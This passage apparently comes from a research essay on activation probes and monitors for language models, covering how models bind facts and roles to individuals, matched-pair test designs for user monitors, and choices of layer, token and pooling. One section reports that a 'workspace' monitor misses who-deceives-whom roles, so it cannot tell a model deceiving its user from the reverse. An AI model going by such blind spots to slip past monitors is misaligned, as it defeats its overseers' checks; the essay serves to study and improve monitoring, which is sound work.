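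- Everyone in the texts had a common first name. The experiments don't show whether the method can link a fact to "I", which it would have to do in order to monitor users.

### Who did what to whom

Propositional probes infer a relation from the type of value, so a country always means that the person lives there. This method does not work for a threat, where the monitor has to distinguish the person who made it from the person who received it.

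*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a possible extension. It models a sentence as a sum of products, each combining a word with its role, such as subject or object. Separate subject and object probes constructed from one such model were about as accurate as probes trained for each role.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether one proposed kind of monitor could detect roles, such as who is deceiving whom. The monitor reads a "workspace", a small part of the residual state that people can interpret because its directions correspond to words. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a monitor that lists only concepts would give the same warning for both.

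The researchers used sentences such as these:

| Sentence | The doctor's role | The doctor's position |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | gives treatment | first |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | gives treatment | second |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | receives treatment | first |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | receives treatment | second |

The doctor comes first in one sentence of each kind, so position alone can't reveal the role. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, probes on the last token identified the role with 98% to 99% accuracy when they read the full residual state. Probes that read only the workspace were 57% to 59% accurate, slightly worse than probes that read a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that read only the workspace would therefore miss most of the information about roles.

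Despite their high scores, probes on the full residual state also generalized poorly to new pairs of people. When the researchers trained probes on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on a third, accuracy was below chance at the last token and 59% to 64% at the token for the person. The probes seem to have learned mostly how the roles are represented for particular pairs, which is a problem for a monitor that has to work for people who weren't in its training data.

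The workspace also affected behaviour in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Deleting the workspace's ten most active directions at the person's token lowered the model's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while deleting random directions did far less damage specific to roles. Dawlah and colleagues found no such effect in Qwen3.6-27B, and the result for the smaller Gemma model was unclear because the deletion also impaired its recall of other facts. Pushing activations along a role direction did not change role assignments more than control edits did, but a check of the editing method failed, so the edits may have been too weak.

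### A test that changes only the person

Researchers could carry the matched-pair design over from vision to conversations. In a test of a user monitor, every conversation would contain the same category, and matched wording would take the place of matched distance. The steps are:

1. **Hold the category fixed.** Put a child and an adult in every conversation, so that detecting a child is no help.
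2. **Match the wording.** Use the same words in every version, and check that a classifier based only on word counts does no better than chance.
3. **Vary only the individual.** Make the user the child in half of the conversations and someone else the child in the other half.
4. **Compare layers and components.** Train the same kind of probe on residual states, queries, keys and values at every layer, and test it on people and sentence patterns that it has not seen.
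5. **Intervene.** Exchange the part of the activations that seems to mark the individual, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

Matching the wording takes some care. "I'm 12 and my brother is 34" contains the same words as "I'm 34 and my brother is 12", but the pair "I'm 12" gives the answer away. These four messages avoid that problem:

| Message | Who is 12? |
|---|---|
| My brother and I are 12 and 34. | the brother |
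| My brother and I are 34 and 12. | the user |
| I and my brother are 12 and 34. | the user |
| I and my brother are 34 and 12. | the brother |

Every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, appears equally often with each answer. A classifier that adds up evidence from these words and pairs can only guess, so the surface floor is 50%. This balance matters because Garg found that word patterns alone match the published accuracy of some user probes. Longer phrases such as "I are 12" still predict the answer within this set, which is one reason to test on new sentence patterns.

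The same frame works for beliefs, as in "My brother and I chose B and C". A test for danger could use two older users who both mention that scammers often call people their age. One adds "My sister got a threat, but I didn't", and the other adds "I got a threat, but my sister didn't". Both conversations mention the risk to the group and an actual threat, and they differ only in who received the threat.

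Before testing a probe, the researchers should ask the model who is 12. If it can't answer, a low probe score may only mean that the model processed the sentence incorrectly. The intervention also needs a random edit of equal size as a control. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap would be a useful addition, since swapping the tags of both the people and their ages should restore the original answer.

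Published studies cover parts of this test. Dawlah and colleagues held the people fixed and varied their roles, but they used people with occupations rather than users. In the closest work on users, a variation on Bogdan and Lindsey's "slots" experiments, the user and the assistant each described themselves in one of their turns. Probes detected the same current-entity and prior-entity slots as for invented characters, and no permanent slot for the user.

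If this holds for facts such as being in danger, a probe trained to detect "the person described here is in danger" would probably respond whether that person was the user or a neighbour, so the monitor would also have to identify who was being described. But the study covered traits such as bravery, and it did not intervene on the self-descriptions, so it doesn't show how the model uses what it records about a user.

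### Which layer, which tokens and what kind of probe

A layer that works well for detecting a category may work poorly for detecting an individual. Feng and colleagues used layer 20 for the category probes and layer 15 for the links. They also say the model retrieves a person's tag at around layer 15 and uses it to look up the country at around layer 30, so the best layer may differ between the two tokens. A developer should choose the layer by its score on matched conversations and then report its score on new ones, because picking the best of many layers inflates the score on the conversations used to pick it.

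The last token is a convenient place for a probe to read, and in short sentences it can hold one person's role. In longer texts, it may lack much of what the model could retrieve. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that the last token of Llama-3.1-70B did not hold the contents of all the boxes in a text, even though the model could answer questions about each box. Adding a prompt about the user, such as the unfinished sentence Neplenbroek and colleagues used, can bring information to the last token. The probe then measures what the model can retrieve when prompted, which may differ from what it used to answer.

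Monitors can instead read every token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several ways to combine them, including attention weights and the highest average over a moving window. A plain average can lose the link between a person and a fact, much as pooling can lose the link between a colour and a shape. If each vector were simply the sum of a word and a binding tag, exchanging the ages of a 12-year-old user and a 34-year-old brother would leave the average unchanged, so no probe on it could tell who is 12. A monitor can avoid this by comparing tokens in pairs before it combines them, as propositional probes do. (Real activations also contain information gathered from earlier tokens, so a real average may keep some of the link.)

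Cosine similarity is a poor choice for monitoring individuals because it can hide a difference that a trained probe easily detects, as in the example of the two cars. But a probe can learn a shortcut instead, so its training conversations also need to be matched.

A monitor needs its own test on matched conversations, even if its directions demonstrably affect the model's answers. Feng and colleagues also used gradient descent to find 50 directions that let them successfully swap the tags of two people. But when they used those directions to link facts to people, the probe never recovered all six facts from any of the simple texts.
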